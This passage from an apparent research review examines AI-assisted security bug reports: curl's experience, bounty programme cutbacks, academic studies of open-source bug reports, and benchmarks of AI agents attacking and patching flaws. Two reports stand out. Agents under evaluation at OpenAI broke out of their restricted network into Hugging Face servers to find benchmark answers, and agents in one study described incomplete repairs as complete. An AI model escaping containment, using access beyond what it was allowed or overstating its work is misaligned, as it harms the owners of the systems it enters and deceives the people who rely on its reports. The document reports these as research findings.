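The pressure on the maintainers continued after the pause. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 security flaws, including the first of high severity since October 2023. Later that month, the project began asking researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can take part. The policy gives attackers a little more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix, but Stenberg accepts that risk because the maintainers could no longer keep up.

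The report of the high-severity flaw was made with AI and was clearly useful. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found it using OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report "awesome".

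Later, in November, the same service sent curl a much less useful batch of 45 vulnerability reports, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team agreed that five (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something to fix. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was wrong and suggested a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

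A month earlier, in reply to people who told him to ignore AI slop, Stenberg wrote that slop reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the current problem was "high volume, high quality". He no longer thought "slop" was the right word, because the reports were usually accurate. They were still far too long, and their senders often mistook a bug for a vulnerability. Some described sequences of options that nobody was likely to use. He couldn't just ignore minor flaws, because a researcher can appeal to the organisers of CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and get a real flaw listed anyway.

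By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026. The bounty programme alone had yielded 87 in almost seven years.

### Pauses and limits elsewhere

Some organisations cut back their bug bounties because they receive too many false reports, and others because they receive more true reports than they can fix. These problems call for different remedies, but news stories often treat every cutback as a response to AI slop. curl mainly struggled with false reports in 2025 and with the volume of true ones from the spring of 2026.

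The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions in March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Until then, 80 per cent of the fund's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20 per cent towards fixing them. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, which implies that low-quality reports were the problem. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* is more cautious and says that the statements leave the exact concern unclear. The emphasis on fixing suggests that valid reports were the main difficulty, since false reports contain no flaw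 to fix.

The pause also ended rewards at projects that had not themselves chosen to stop paying. Node.js, one of the programmes whose volume had stayed roughly flat in 2025, had relied on the fund since 2016. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node.js, as a volunteer project, has no budget to replace the money. The project still accepts reports through HackerOne. A count of programmes that have stopped paying would include Node.js, but its inclusion would provide very little information about the reports it was receiving.

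In March 2026 Google began to demand "higher-quality proof" from researchers in its open-source programme, which covers software the company releases, such as the programming language Go. Researchers could provide such proof with or without AI. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes the announcement but presents it as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions. From 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) gives the company's reason, which was that automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid. The halt does not cover the whole programme, and Google may still take reports about some of the same code through its cloud programme. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

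In June 2026 Apple introduced a cap on submissions and a 30-day cooling-off period, though researchers can ask for a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple, too, blamed amateurs using AI for a high volume of poor-quality reports, some of which described no actual vulnerability, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

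The best-known researcher to reach Apple's cap, however, had a real flaw to report. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, reports that the Italian security start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One, in the screen-sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple's system blocked the report because Bynario had reached its limit. Bitdefender adds that the firm had filed only 13 reports in 2025 and early 2026, before it used AI, and that Apple has since received the details of the blocked flaw. Bynario benefits from the publicity, and both the count of 50 and the flaw's black-market price of $100,000 to $200,000 are its own estimates. But the episode shows that a cap on reports per person limits productive researchers as well as people sending rubbish.

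Google and Apple also help to explain why curl's reports improved. When someone asked Stenberg what had changed, he replied, under his handle bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tools clearly explain part of the improvement, but he had also ended the rewards only weeks before it. In April he asked other open-source maintainers on Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said they did, including Ruby, whose reports had not risen in 2025. The poll was informal, and maintainers who had not seen the trend had little reason to answer.

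Google was still paying for reports in October, and most of its automated submissions were invalid, whereas curl, which no longer paid, had hardly any slop. This suggests that better tools alone were not enough to get rid of slop. The most plausible reading is that better tools brought in the good reports, while the end of rewards kept many of the bad ones away. The evidence is thin, because Google and curl have different code and may also define a valid report differently. Rewards also can't explain everything, because the FOSDEM project had a flood without ever offering one.

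### What triage costs

If a share *p* of reports is valid, a team has to review an average of 1/*p* reports to find one real flaw. In 2025, curl's valid share fell from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. If a review takes an hour, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 7 hours to 20. At the 25 per cent reported by the Financial Times, it would be 4 hours.

The assumed hour per review was too low for curl. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If 5 per cent of reports are valid, reviewers spend between 30 and 240 hours for each real flaw they find. Some of the volunteers had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single convincing fake could take up all of that time.

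Reviews per real flaw are a good measure of wasted effort but not of total work, because someone also has to fix whatever the team confirms. At curl, that means writing a patch, working out which versions have the flaw and publishing an advisory. The table below assumes one hour for each review and ten hours for each repair. The weekly numbers of reports are rough estimates based on Stenberg's statements that the May 2026 rate was more than one a day, about double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

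| Period | Reports a week | Valid share | Reviews per real flaw | Review hours a week | Repair hours a week | Total hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 | 15% | 6.7 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | 20 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 15% | 6.7 | 7 | 10.5 | 17.5 |

In 2026 the number of reviews per real flaw returned to its old level, but the total work was more than three times that of 2025. The last row implies about one confirmed vulnerability a week, which fits Stenberg's expectation in May that curl would pass thirty for the year before the end of June. If anything, the row understates the fixes, because it leaves out ordinary bugs, which made up about 43 per cent of curl's vulnerability reports for much of 2026.

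On the same figures, a perfect filter, which rejected every invalid report before a person saw it, would have saved curl about 63 per cent of the total hours in 2025 and 34 per cent in May 2026. Even with the filter, the team would have had more than twice as much work in May 2026 as it had in 2025 without one. If a repair is assumed to take three hours instead of ten, the savings become 83 and 59 per cent. Under both assumptions, the filter saves a smaller share in 2026 because fixing real flaws takes up more of the total, and only more people can reduce that burden. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. During the July pause, when only customers with a paid support contract could get help with security problems, no new company signed up.

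HackerOne has responded mainly by filtering, with identity checks for researchers and automatic closure of clearly bad reports. This may well help programmes in Google's position, but it does much less for a small project whose reports are mostly correct.

### How far to trust the counts

HackerOne's growth figures include every report, whether or not AI was involved. The company attributes the rise to AI because of the timing and what its staff see in the reports. That is probably right, given how many other organisations noticed the same thing. But volume also depends on how many programmes the platform hosts and how many researchers it attracts, and HackerOne doesn't separate these effects. Its new identity checks may also have kept out some reports.

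Lee's timeline has AI-driven volume begin in February 2026 and labels January the "human-only submission era", which is not literally true. HackerOne's own survey had found wide use of AI in the summer of 2025, and the company had counted more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents by then. In May 2025, Ars Technica's *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025) quoted HackerOne's Rice as seeing better reports overall because AI helped researchers write clearly. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* mentions two obvious AI slop reports among that week's six on HackerOne, and says that AI-powered tools had discovered all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

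February may still be a real turning point for the number of reports, if not for the use of AI. Curl's reports also improved around then. But some earlier reports were already made with AI, so treating the period before February as a baseline without AI would underestimate how much AI had already changed reporting and attribute the slop of 2025 to humans alone.

Researchers' own declarations can undercount AI use because some researchers hide it. The curl project once added a question to its submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They had good reason to stop, because curl was banning people who sent AI slop and ridiculing them in public.

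Wordfence argues that its researchers have no incentive to misreport AI use, since it pays the same with or without AI. This makes its figures more trustworthy than the answers to curl's question, though researchers might still expect a declared AI report to be read more sceptically. If so, the true share of AI-involved reports is above 66 per cent, which would also help to explain the rise in reports without declared AI. Part of the increase from 16 per cent could then come from researchers becoming more willing to admit they use AI, though this is unlikely to explain all of such a large change within a few months.

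Stenberg judges for himself whether a report involved AI, and said he could generally tell from the wording, length and level of detail. By October he believed that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved it. His method doesn't rely on researchers being honest, but it mainly detects AI writing, while Wordfence's question covers any AI help with the research. Like the surveys, neither count can show how many flaws AI was the first to identify.

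The share of valid reports can also change for reasons unrelated to researchers. Since the autumn, the curl team has deliberately raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 scanner findings it classed as ordinary bugs in November might have counted as vulnerabilities in April. A lower confirmation rate at the end of 2026 would therefore not prove that reports had become worse.

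The recovery Stenberg announced in April was also based on a small number of reports. Curl had been back on HackerOne for about seven weeks and had probably received around fifty reports, so two or three more or fewer confirmations would have moved the rate by about five percentage points. His later figures make the recovery more convincing, since in November he described the scanner's 11 per cent as below the average for 2026. But curl is a single project with well over a thousand reports in its whole history, far fewer than the 120,918 in one academic study.

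## Academic studies of open-source bug reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. It traces what AI did in each report and how the maintainers judged it, which surveys and submission counts can't do. Most of the reports concern ordinary bugs, so the study is only indirect evidence about bug bounties. But it applies one method to many projects, and the researchers don't sell triage services.

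### How the researchers chose and labelled the reports

Liu and colleagues started with the 100 most-starred GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages. Users star a repository to bookmark it, so stars are a rough measure of popularity. The researchers excluded tutorials, lists and any project with no new issues (public entries for bugs, requests and questions) in 2026. They also excluded projects with fewer than 500 issues over the whole period, and those with more than 4,000 so that a few huge projects would not dominate the results. They drew 100 projects at random from the 376 that qualified and added the Linux kernel. The sample therefore represents popular, fairly busy projects and is weak evidence about small libraries with one maintainer.

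Each report received one of four labels. A report is "AI-discovered" if AI first identified the possible bug, and "AI-assisted" if a person ran into the bug and AI helped with the rest. It is "suspected" if maintainers thought AI had written it but nobody confirmed this. Everything else is "other", including reports whose authors used AI and didn't mention it. The researchers count the first three labels as AI-involved.

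The projects' discussions contained half a million comments, so a language model, GLM 5.3, did the labelling. It followed written definitions that the researchers had developed by reading reports from three projects. A second model, from DeepSeek, labelled everything again, and three human reviewers settled the cases where the two disagreed. This method misses any mistake that both models make, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. The reviewers also read 500 items that the first model had classed as bug reports and agreed with every classification, although recognising a bug report is easier than working out whether AI found the bug.

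The researchers mostly compared AI-involved reports with others from the same project and quarter. Suppose project A's maintainers confirm 80 per cent of the reports they decide on and project B's confirm 40 per cent, whether or not AI was involved. If A receives 80 of every 100 AI-involved reports but only 20 of every 100 others, and B receives the rest, 72 per cent of the AI-involved reports will be valid, against 48 per cent of the others. Comparing reports within each project removes this gap, which AI did not cause.

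### How much AI the reports involved

The researchers found 3,000 AI-involved reports, of which 2,508 were AI-assisted, 396 AI-discovered and 96 suspected. AI-involved reports made up 0.7 per cent of all bug reports in 2024, 1.9 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2026 alone the figure was 11.1 per cent.

The total number of reports changed much less than at HackerOne or Wordfence. Liu and colleagues call it relatively stable, though judging by their rounded percentages, the monthly number in 2026 was somewhere between 6 and 45 per cent above the average for the previous two years. One likely reason for the smaller change is that 70 per cent of AI-assisted reports began with someone running into a problem while using the software, and many of those people would presumably have reported it anyway.

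AI-discovered reports are more like the ones that have flooded bounty programmes. The number of AI-discovered reports rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. About half came from reading source code, and only 14 per cent came from ordinary use of the software.

Among the AI-assisted reports that described what AI did, 56 per cent mentioned diagnosing the problem, 42 per cent proposing a fix, 33 per cent writing the report and 13 per cent reproducing or testing the bug. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, report writing was the most common use. The two groups do different work, which may explain the difference, but people may also be more willing to mention AI's help with diagnosis than with writing.

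### Whether the reports were valid

The researchers rated 51 per cent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34 per cent of the others. The gap was about nine percentage points among reports from the same project and quarter. AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636.

Maintainers confirmed 61 per cent of the AI-involved reports they decided and 51 per cent of the others. Within the same project and quarter, however, the rate for AI-involved reports was 0.37 points lower, a difference well within chance. AI-involved reports had mostly gone to projects, or arrived at times, with higher confirmation rates. By this measure, they were about as likely to be right as other reports, which is a better result than complaints about AI slop would suggest.

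A high rate of invalid reports is normal for such projects. In *IssueLighter*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 520 issues from three Python projects and found that 49 per cent were invalid. Their sample includes feature requests and doesn't separate reports by AI use, but maintainers in the larger study rejected almost the same share of decided "other" reports, also 49 per cent.

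AI-discovered reports can vary in accuracy. In January 2026 a security product running Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent ten findings to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser. One finding described an attack that required control of a particular web address, but the project replied that the address was fixed in the code. In March someone told OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that Claude had found a backwards check for missing keys. The code was meant to stop if either of two inputs was missing, but it carried on if either was present. A maintainer confirmed the mistake and promised a fix and new tests. Incorrect technical claims like the one about Browser-use were about 14 percentage points more common among rejected AI-discovered reports than among other rejected reports.

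Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the share judged valid rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after adjustment for project and AI role. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 3.7 to 6.1 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. An upward trend also fits curl's recovery in 2026. But Liu and colleagues calculated the trend only for AI-involved reports. If maintainers began to confirm more reports of every kind, part of the rise would be unrelated to AI.

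The trend also leaves out undecided reports, whose share of AI-involved reports rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Maintainers had little time to judge some of the recent ones, since the researchers stopped collecting verdicts on 24 October. The trend remained when the researchers excluded the latest quarter, so the short time can't explain all of it. But if maintainers now confirm the clear cases and leave doubtful ones unanswered, the valid share can rise even if the reports are no better.

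### Which uses of AI went with valid reports

Liu and colleagues next looked for features that valid reports had in common, using 68,773 decided reports, and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds that a report is valid are the number of valid reports divided by the number of invalid ones. If 60 of 100 decided reports without AI help in reproducing the bug are valid, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The researchers found an odds ratio of 2.25 for AI help with reproduction, so the odds with that help would be 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375. That is 3.375 valid reports for every invalid one, so the valid share would be 3.375/4.375, or 77 per cent, which is far from double the original 60 per cent. If the share had started at 90 per cent, it would reach only 95.

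The table applies the same calculation to all six uses of AI.

| AI helped with | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Valid share, if 60% without this help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 77% (64 to 87) |
| Diagnosis | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 68% (62 to 74) |
| Proposing a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 67% (60 to 73) |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 61% (54 to 68) |
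| Finding related information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 58% (52 to 64) |
| Planning or scripting the debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 50% (37 to 63) |

Only reproduction and diagnosis were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Proposing a fix narrowly missed significance, although its odds ratio was almost the same as that for diagnosis. The intervals for diagnosis and report writing overlap too much to show that one is associated with better reports than the other. The evidence for reproduction is stronger, but the effect could be small or very large.

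The finding that AI writing made no difference comes from a calculation that also adjusts for how complete a report is. Highly complete reports had odds of being valid 1.59 times those of moderately complete ones. If AI writing helps by making reports more complete, the calculation attributes that benefit to completeness. The result therefore suggests only that AI writing adds little beyond any such benefit.

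None of these associations proves that AI help made a report valid. Someone who gets a model to build a working test may be more careful in general, or may have found a bug that is easy to reproduce and confirm. To test whether AI help makes reports more likely to be valid, an experiment would have to assign it at random among people with similar bugs.

### How maintainers treated the reports

A reproducer is the code, input or set of steps that triggers a bug. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 openly AI-generated reproducers (23.53 per cent), compared with 5.14 per cent of the others. With such a small sample, the true rejection rate for AI-generated reproducers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 40 per cent, but chance alone does not easily explain the gap. Maintainers also used 13 of the 34 (38 per cent), compared with 27 per cent of the others, though that difference could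 be due to chance.

A bug can be real even if its reproducer is faulty. In reports they confirmed, maintainers still rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes, counting material from both people and AI. A valid report can therefore contain an explanation that points to the wrong part of the code.

AI-assisted reports received 0.46 more maintainer actions each within 30 days than comparable reports. These actions included requests for information, tests and suggested fixes. AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer, and less than a fifth got any reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to pursue a possible bug that no user has encountered, particularly if nobody is available to answer questions. Their explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

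Maintainers are using AI too. The share of their replies that openly involved it rose from 0.07 per cent in 2024 to 3.40 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two-thirds of the AI-involved replies, and five projects accounted for most of those in 2026.

### The researchers' own 53 reports

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into advice for reporters and followed it themselves in 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs. Each report included the tested version, the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to run and the error trace. The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest version, and colleagues checked that the test used the software correctly. The submitters disclosed the use of AI in each report and answered maintainers' questions.

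Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports, or 69.81 per cent. They had not decided on 14, and the acceptance rate among the other 39 was 94.87 per cent. The paper compares the lower rate with the 25.51 per cent of AI-discovered reports in the main dataset that maintainers confirmed.

| AI-discovered reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid, of all | Valid, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
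| Liu and colleagues' own | 37 | 2 | 14 | 69.8% | 94.9% |
| Main dataset | 101 | 48 | 247 | 25.5% | 67.8% |

The gap between the researchers' rate and the dataset's depends on how undecided reports are counted. It is 44 points if they count as failures and 27 points if they are excluded, and it would be only eight points if they all proved valid (96 per cent against 88). More of the researchers' advantage came from getting a verdict than from a higher rate of valid verdicts. Their reports were about twice as likely to get a verdict (74 per cent against 38), and those that got one were about 1.4 times as likely to be judged valid.

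The advice may well be good, but this comparison can't show how much it helps because it wasn't a controlled test. The researchers found all 53 bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it fails. A fuzzer supplies the input that caused the failure, so a reproducer comes almost automatically. Only 17 of the 396 AI-discovered reports in the main dataset came from fuzzing, while about half came from reading code. The researchers also had technical expertise, reviewed their findings before sending them and chose where to send them. A fair test would use similar findings and choose at random which reports follow the advice.

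### Reports missing from the public record

Projects generally ask people to report vulnerabilities in private, so a study of public issues misses many of the reports that matter most to bug bounties. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, counts entries in the CVE catalogue instead. The number of entries that credit a system based on a language model grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 14.8. This count includes flaws first reported in private but leaves out reports that projects rejected.

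Even real bounty reports can give a misleading estimate of how many submissions are valid. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne programmes had made public, and 86 per cent were valid. The Financial Times put the share at 25 per cent for recent submissions. Programmes have little reason to publish invalid reports, which probably explains much of the difference.

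Zheng and colleagues also found that researchers with better reputations tended to get better verdicts on nearly identical reports. Verdicts can also be wrong. When Ran and colleagues challenged maintainers' decisions on four disputed issues, the maintainers accepted all four challenges. In all these studies, "valid" means that someone accepted the report, which usually but not always means the bug is real.

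Undeclared AI use is a larger problem for the 8.3 per cent figure. If half of the people who used AI said so, the true share would be 16.6 per cent. The real disclosure rate is unknown, but it can be very low. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found that only 13.9 per cent of the pull requests that maintainers had called AI slop disclosed AI use at the outset. Careful contributors may disclose more often, so that rate can't simply be applied to bug reports. Undeclared use also puts AI-involved reports into the "other" group, which could hide a real difference in validity between reports made with and without AI.

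### Studies of code submissions and maintainers' workload

Several other studies from 2026 cover pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can merge or turn down. Their findings may not apply to bug reports, because a pull request gives the maintainer code to review, while a bug report leaves someone else to find the cause and write the fix.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, where developers described spending more time on review than AI had saved in writing. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. They found the posts by searching for the phrase "ai slop", which people mostly use to complain, so the study can explain what bothers developers but not how common the problem is.

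In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used the records of 294 projects from 2023 and 2024 to predict activity in 2025, then compared the prediction with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8 per cent above the prediction, or about 520 extra a week, which is fewer than two per project. The change varied widely between projects, and Kibana, a data dashboard, went from 364 a week to 545. For people who contributed only once, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18 per cent below the prediction, a fall from roughly 50 per cent to 41.

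The same study found 8 per cent fewer issues than predicted, although the researchers had expected an increase. When they repeated the analysis as if the change had come a year earlier, they still found an effect on issues, so this result is unreliable. They also couldn't see who had used AI. The increase in pull requests fits the complaints about AI, but other changes in 2025 could have contributed.

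Raskin and colleagues counted only pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop or AI spam. They found 1,786 in 76 of 10,000 popular projects, and two projects accounted for 42 per cent of them. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. Maintainers merged fewer than 1 per cent, as would be expected for code they had labelled this way. Half of the unmerged requests closed within about six hours, but this does not measure how long anyone worked on them. The count misses projects that reject such code without using these words, and part of the rise may come from the growing popularity of the word "slop".

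*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 600 rejected pull requests from AI agents and attributes 38 per cent of the rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request and only 22 per cent to problems in the code. Others failed for reasons such as duplicating existing work. A pull request that reviewers neglected can therefore be mistaken for a poor one, as can an AI-discovered bug report.

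*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. Maintainers had merged 52 per cent, and 15 per cent were still open. Excluding the open ones, the merged share was 62 per cent. An automated code checker raised at least one new security warning in 15 per cent of the 675, though a warning is not a confirmed flaw. The data end in August 2025, so they describe much weaker agents than those now in use.

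## Tests of AI agents at finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Survey answers and bug reports reflect the combined work of researchers and their tools. To see what an AI agent can do alone, researchers give it a program with a known flaw and score the result. Others have tested agents on a real network or on live bounty programmes. Agents can now find real flaws without help, but the evidence that they repair them properly is weaker.

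### How a test is built

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 40 real bounties, worth $10 to $30,485, in 25 open-source systems. One system is Lunary, a platform for developers of AI products. A user could delete another organisation's project because the software didn't check who owned it, a mistake much like the one in the invoice example. The researchers installed the vulnerable version with a working server and database. They also wrote their own attack and repair to confirm that an agent could exploit and fix the flaw.

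BountyBench tests AI agents on three tasks. For detection, the agent receives the code and must find a flaw without a hint. For exploitation, it also receives the details of a flaw and must write a working attack. For patching, it receives the flaw's details and must change the code so that the attack fails.

A program grades each attempt. In the detection task, an attack has to work on the vulnerable version and fail on a repaired one, which shows that the agent used the flaw in question. A patch has to stop the known attack, and the patched software must still pass its ordinary tests. An agent may get no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't in the benchmark, even though a bounty programme might pay for it.

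Published answers can also distort the test's results, because a model may have read the original bounty report in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose mostly recent bounties and compared their publication dates with each model's training cutoff. Agents can also search for answers during a test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their restricted network and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for solutions to a benchmark. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) treats this as both a demonstration of attacking ability and a failure to contain the test.

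Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, allowing each up to three attempts per task. The best agent at detection found 5 of the 40 flaws. When given details of the flaws, the best agent at exploitation succeeded on 27, and the two best at patching each fixed 36. The models all date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that finding the flaw was then by far the hardest task. When the researchers told the agents what general type of weakness to look for, the value of the flaws they found nearly doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705.

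The paper reports that agents completed patches worth $69,508, but that figure adds up eight agents' results, so a flaw that all eight repaired counts eight times. The highest total for a single agent was $14,422 for 36 patches, less than half the largest bounty in the collection. Bounties are a reasonable sign of how much a flaw mattered to one organisation, but a few large bounties can dominate any total.

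### Attack and repair

Heldt and colleagues compared attack and repair using newer models. They tested agents working alone, so the results can't show how much AI improves a human researcher's work.

One part of the study used 209 publicly disclosed memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. The agents received details of the crash each flaw caused, so they did not have to discover the flaw themselves. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and the flaw no longer appeared.

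| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be better at repairing flaws than attacking them, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 15.1 points, so there may be no real difference. It repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5, and its balance looks better only because it failed at 40 more attacks. For a defender choosing a model for repairs, the repair rate is therefore a better guide than the gap between attack and repair, which can shrink without any improvement in defence.

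The other part of the study used five software environments whose flaws had no published advisory or fix, to keep the agents from relying on public answers. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched, and the researchers built the fifth themselves. This part tested seven combinations of a model and its supporting software, and graders gave partial credit between 0 and 1.

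Whether attack or repair scored higher depended on the environment. Repair scored higher in two of the five environments, by 0.50 to 0.33 and by 0.38 to 0.32. Attack scored higher in the other three, and in two of those the average repair score was zero. The rules may explain part of this, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a repair must stop the attack and keep the program working. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't represent the same achievement in both roles. The researchers also picked software they knew well, and five environments are far too few to represent software in general. But the results count against any simple claim that AI favours attackers or defenders.

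A repair that stops the original exploit may still be incomplete. After the original exploit had stopped working, Heldt and colleagues tried other exploits, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18 per cent), which are stretches of testing in which the software did not change. Many intervals came from the same sessions, and some captured unfinished work, so the 18 per cent figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

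In a separate experiment, an attacking agent could read the defending agent's patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail.

The agents' accounts of their repairs were also unreliable. In the nonpublic environments, agents described 12 repairs with known scores as complete, but 9 of these received less than full marks. A bounty programme could likewise accept an incomplete repair if it closes a report when the researcher's proof of concept stops working.

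### Agents compared with professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers had built one of the AI systems, ARTEMIS, which directs several agents at once and checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers scored each finding for severity and technical difficulty.

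One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. It would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, since two professionals had 13 each. Eight of the professionals made no invalid submissions.

The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour the paper gives for a professional. The paper's summary compares that $60 with $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", which is easy to misread because the $18 version came seventh and only 6 of its 11 findings were valid. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the research team member who watched every run and could stop it.

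The software around a model made a large difference to its score. GPT-5 scored 53 points inside ARTEMIS, 39 inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 19 inside a simpler research agent. A poor result may therefore reflect the agent's tools as much as the model.

Agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the professionals found a critical flaw through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which handled such interfaces badly, missed it until the researchers gave it hints. But ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its pages. With ten people and a handful of agent runs, the study was too small for statistical tests, and the models are now more than a year old. The evidence that an agent could already do useful work on a real network matters more than the ranking.

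### Autonomous systems on bounty platforms

The security company XBOW entered its AI system in HackerOne's bounty programmes, where the organisations that received its findings judged them. The system reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, and *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 submissions. Programmes had resolved 130 and acknowledged but not resolved another 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. The post also states that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which these figures contradict.

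The system's measured accuracy depends on how duplicates are counted. Of the 886 reports in the five closed categories, 641 (72 per cent) were genuine if duplicates count as real flaws, which is the rate given in *SoK*. Without duplicates, 433 (49 per cent) were both real and new. The higher figure is a better measure of whether the system recognises a flaw, and the lower one of how often it reported a flaw that was new to the programme.

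HackerOne's 2025 report counted just over 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents. According to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans*, 560 of them, or 49 per cent, were valid. If the total included XBOW's submissions, XBOW probably supplied most of them, and the validity rate is weak evidence about other autonomous tools.

XBOW describes its findings as fully automated, but its staff reviewed them before submission because HackerOne's policy required it. The staff could hold back weak reports, so the results reflect both the system and its reviewers. Findings went through automatic checks before the human review. For instance, a separate program would test whether the effect the agent claimed had really occurred. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, quoted in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, said there were good reasons "not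 to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

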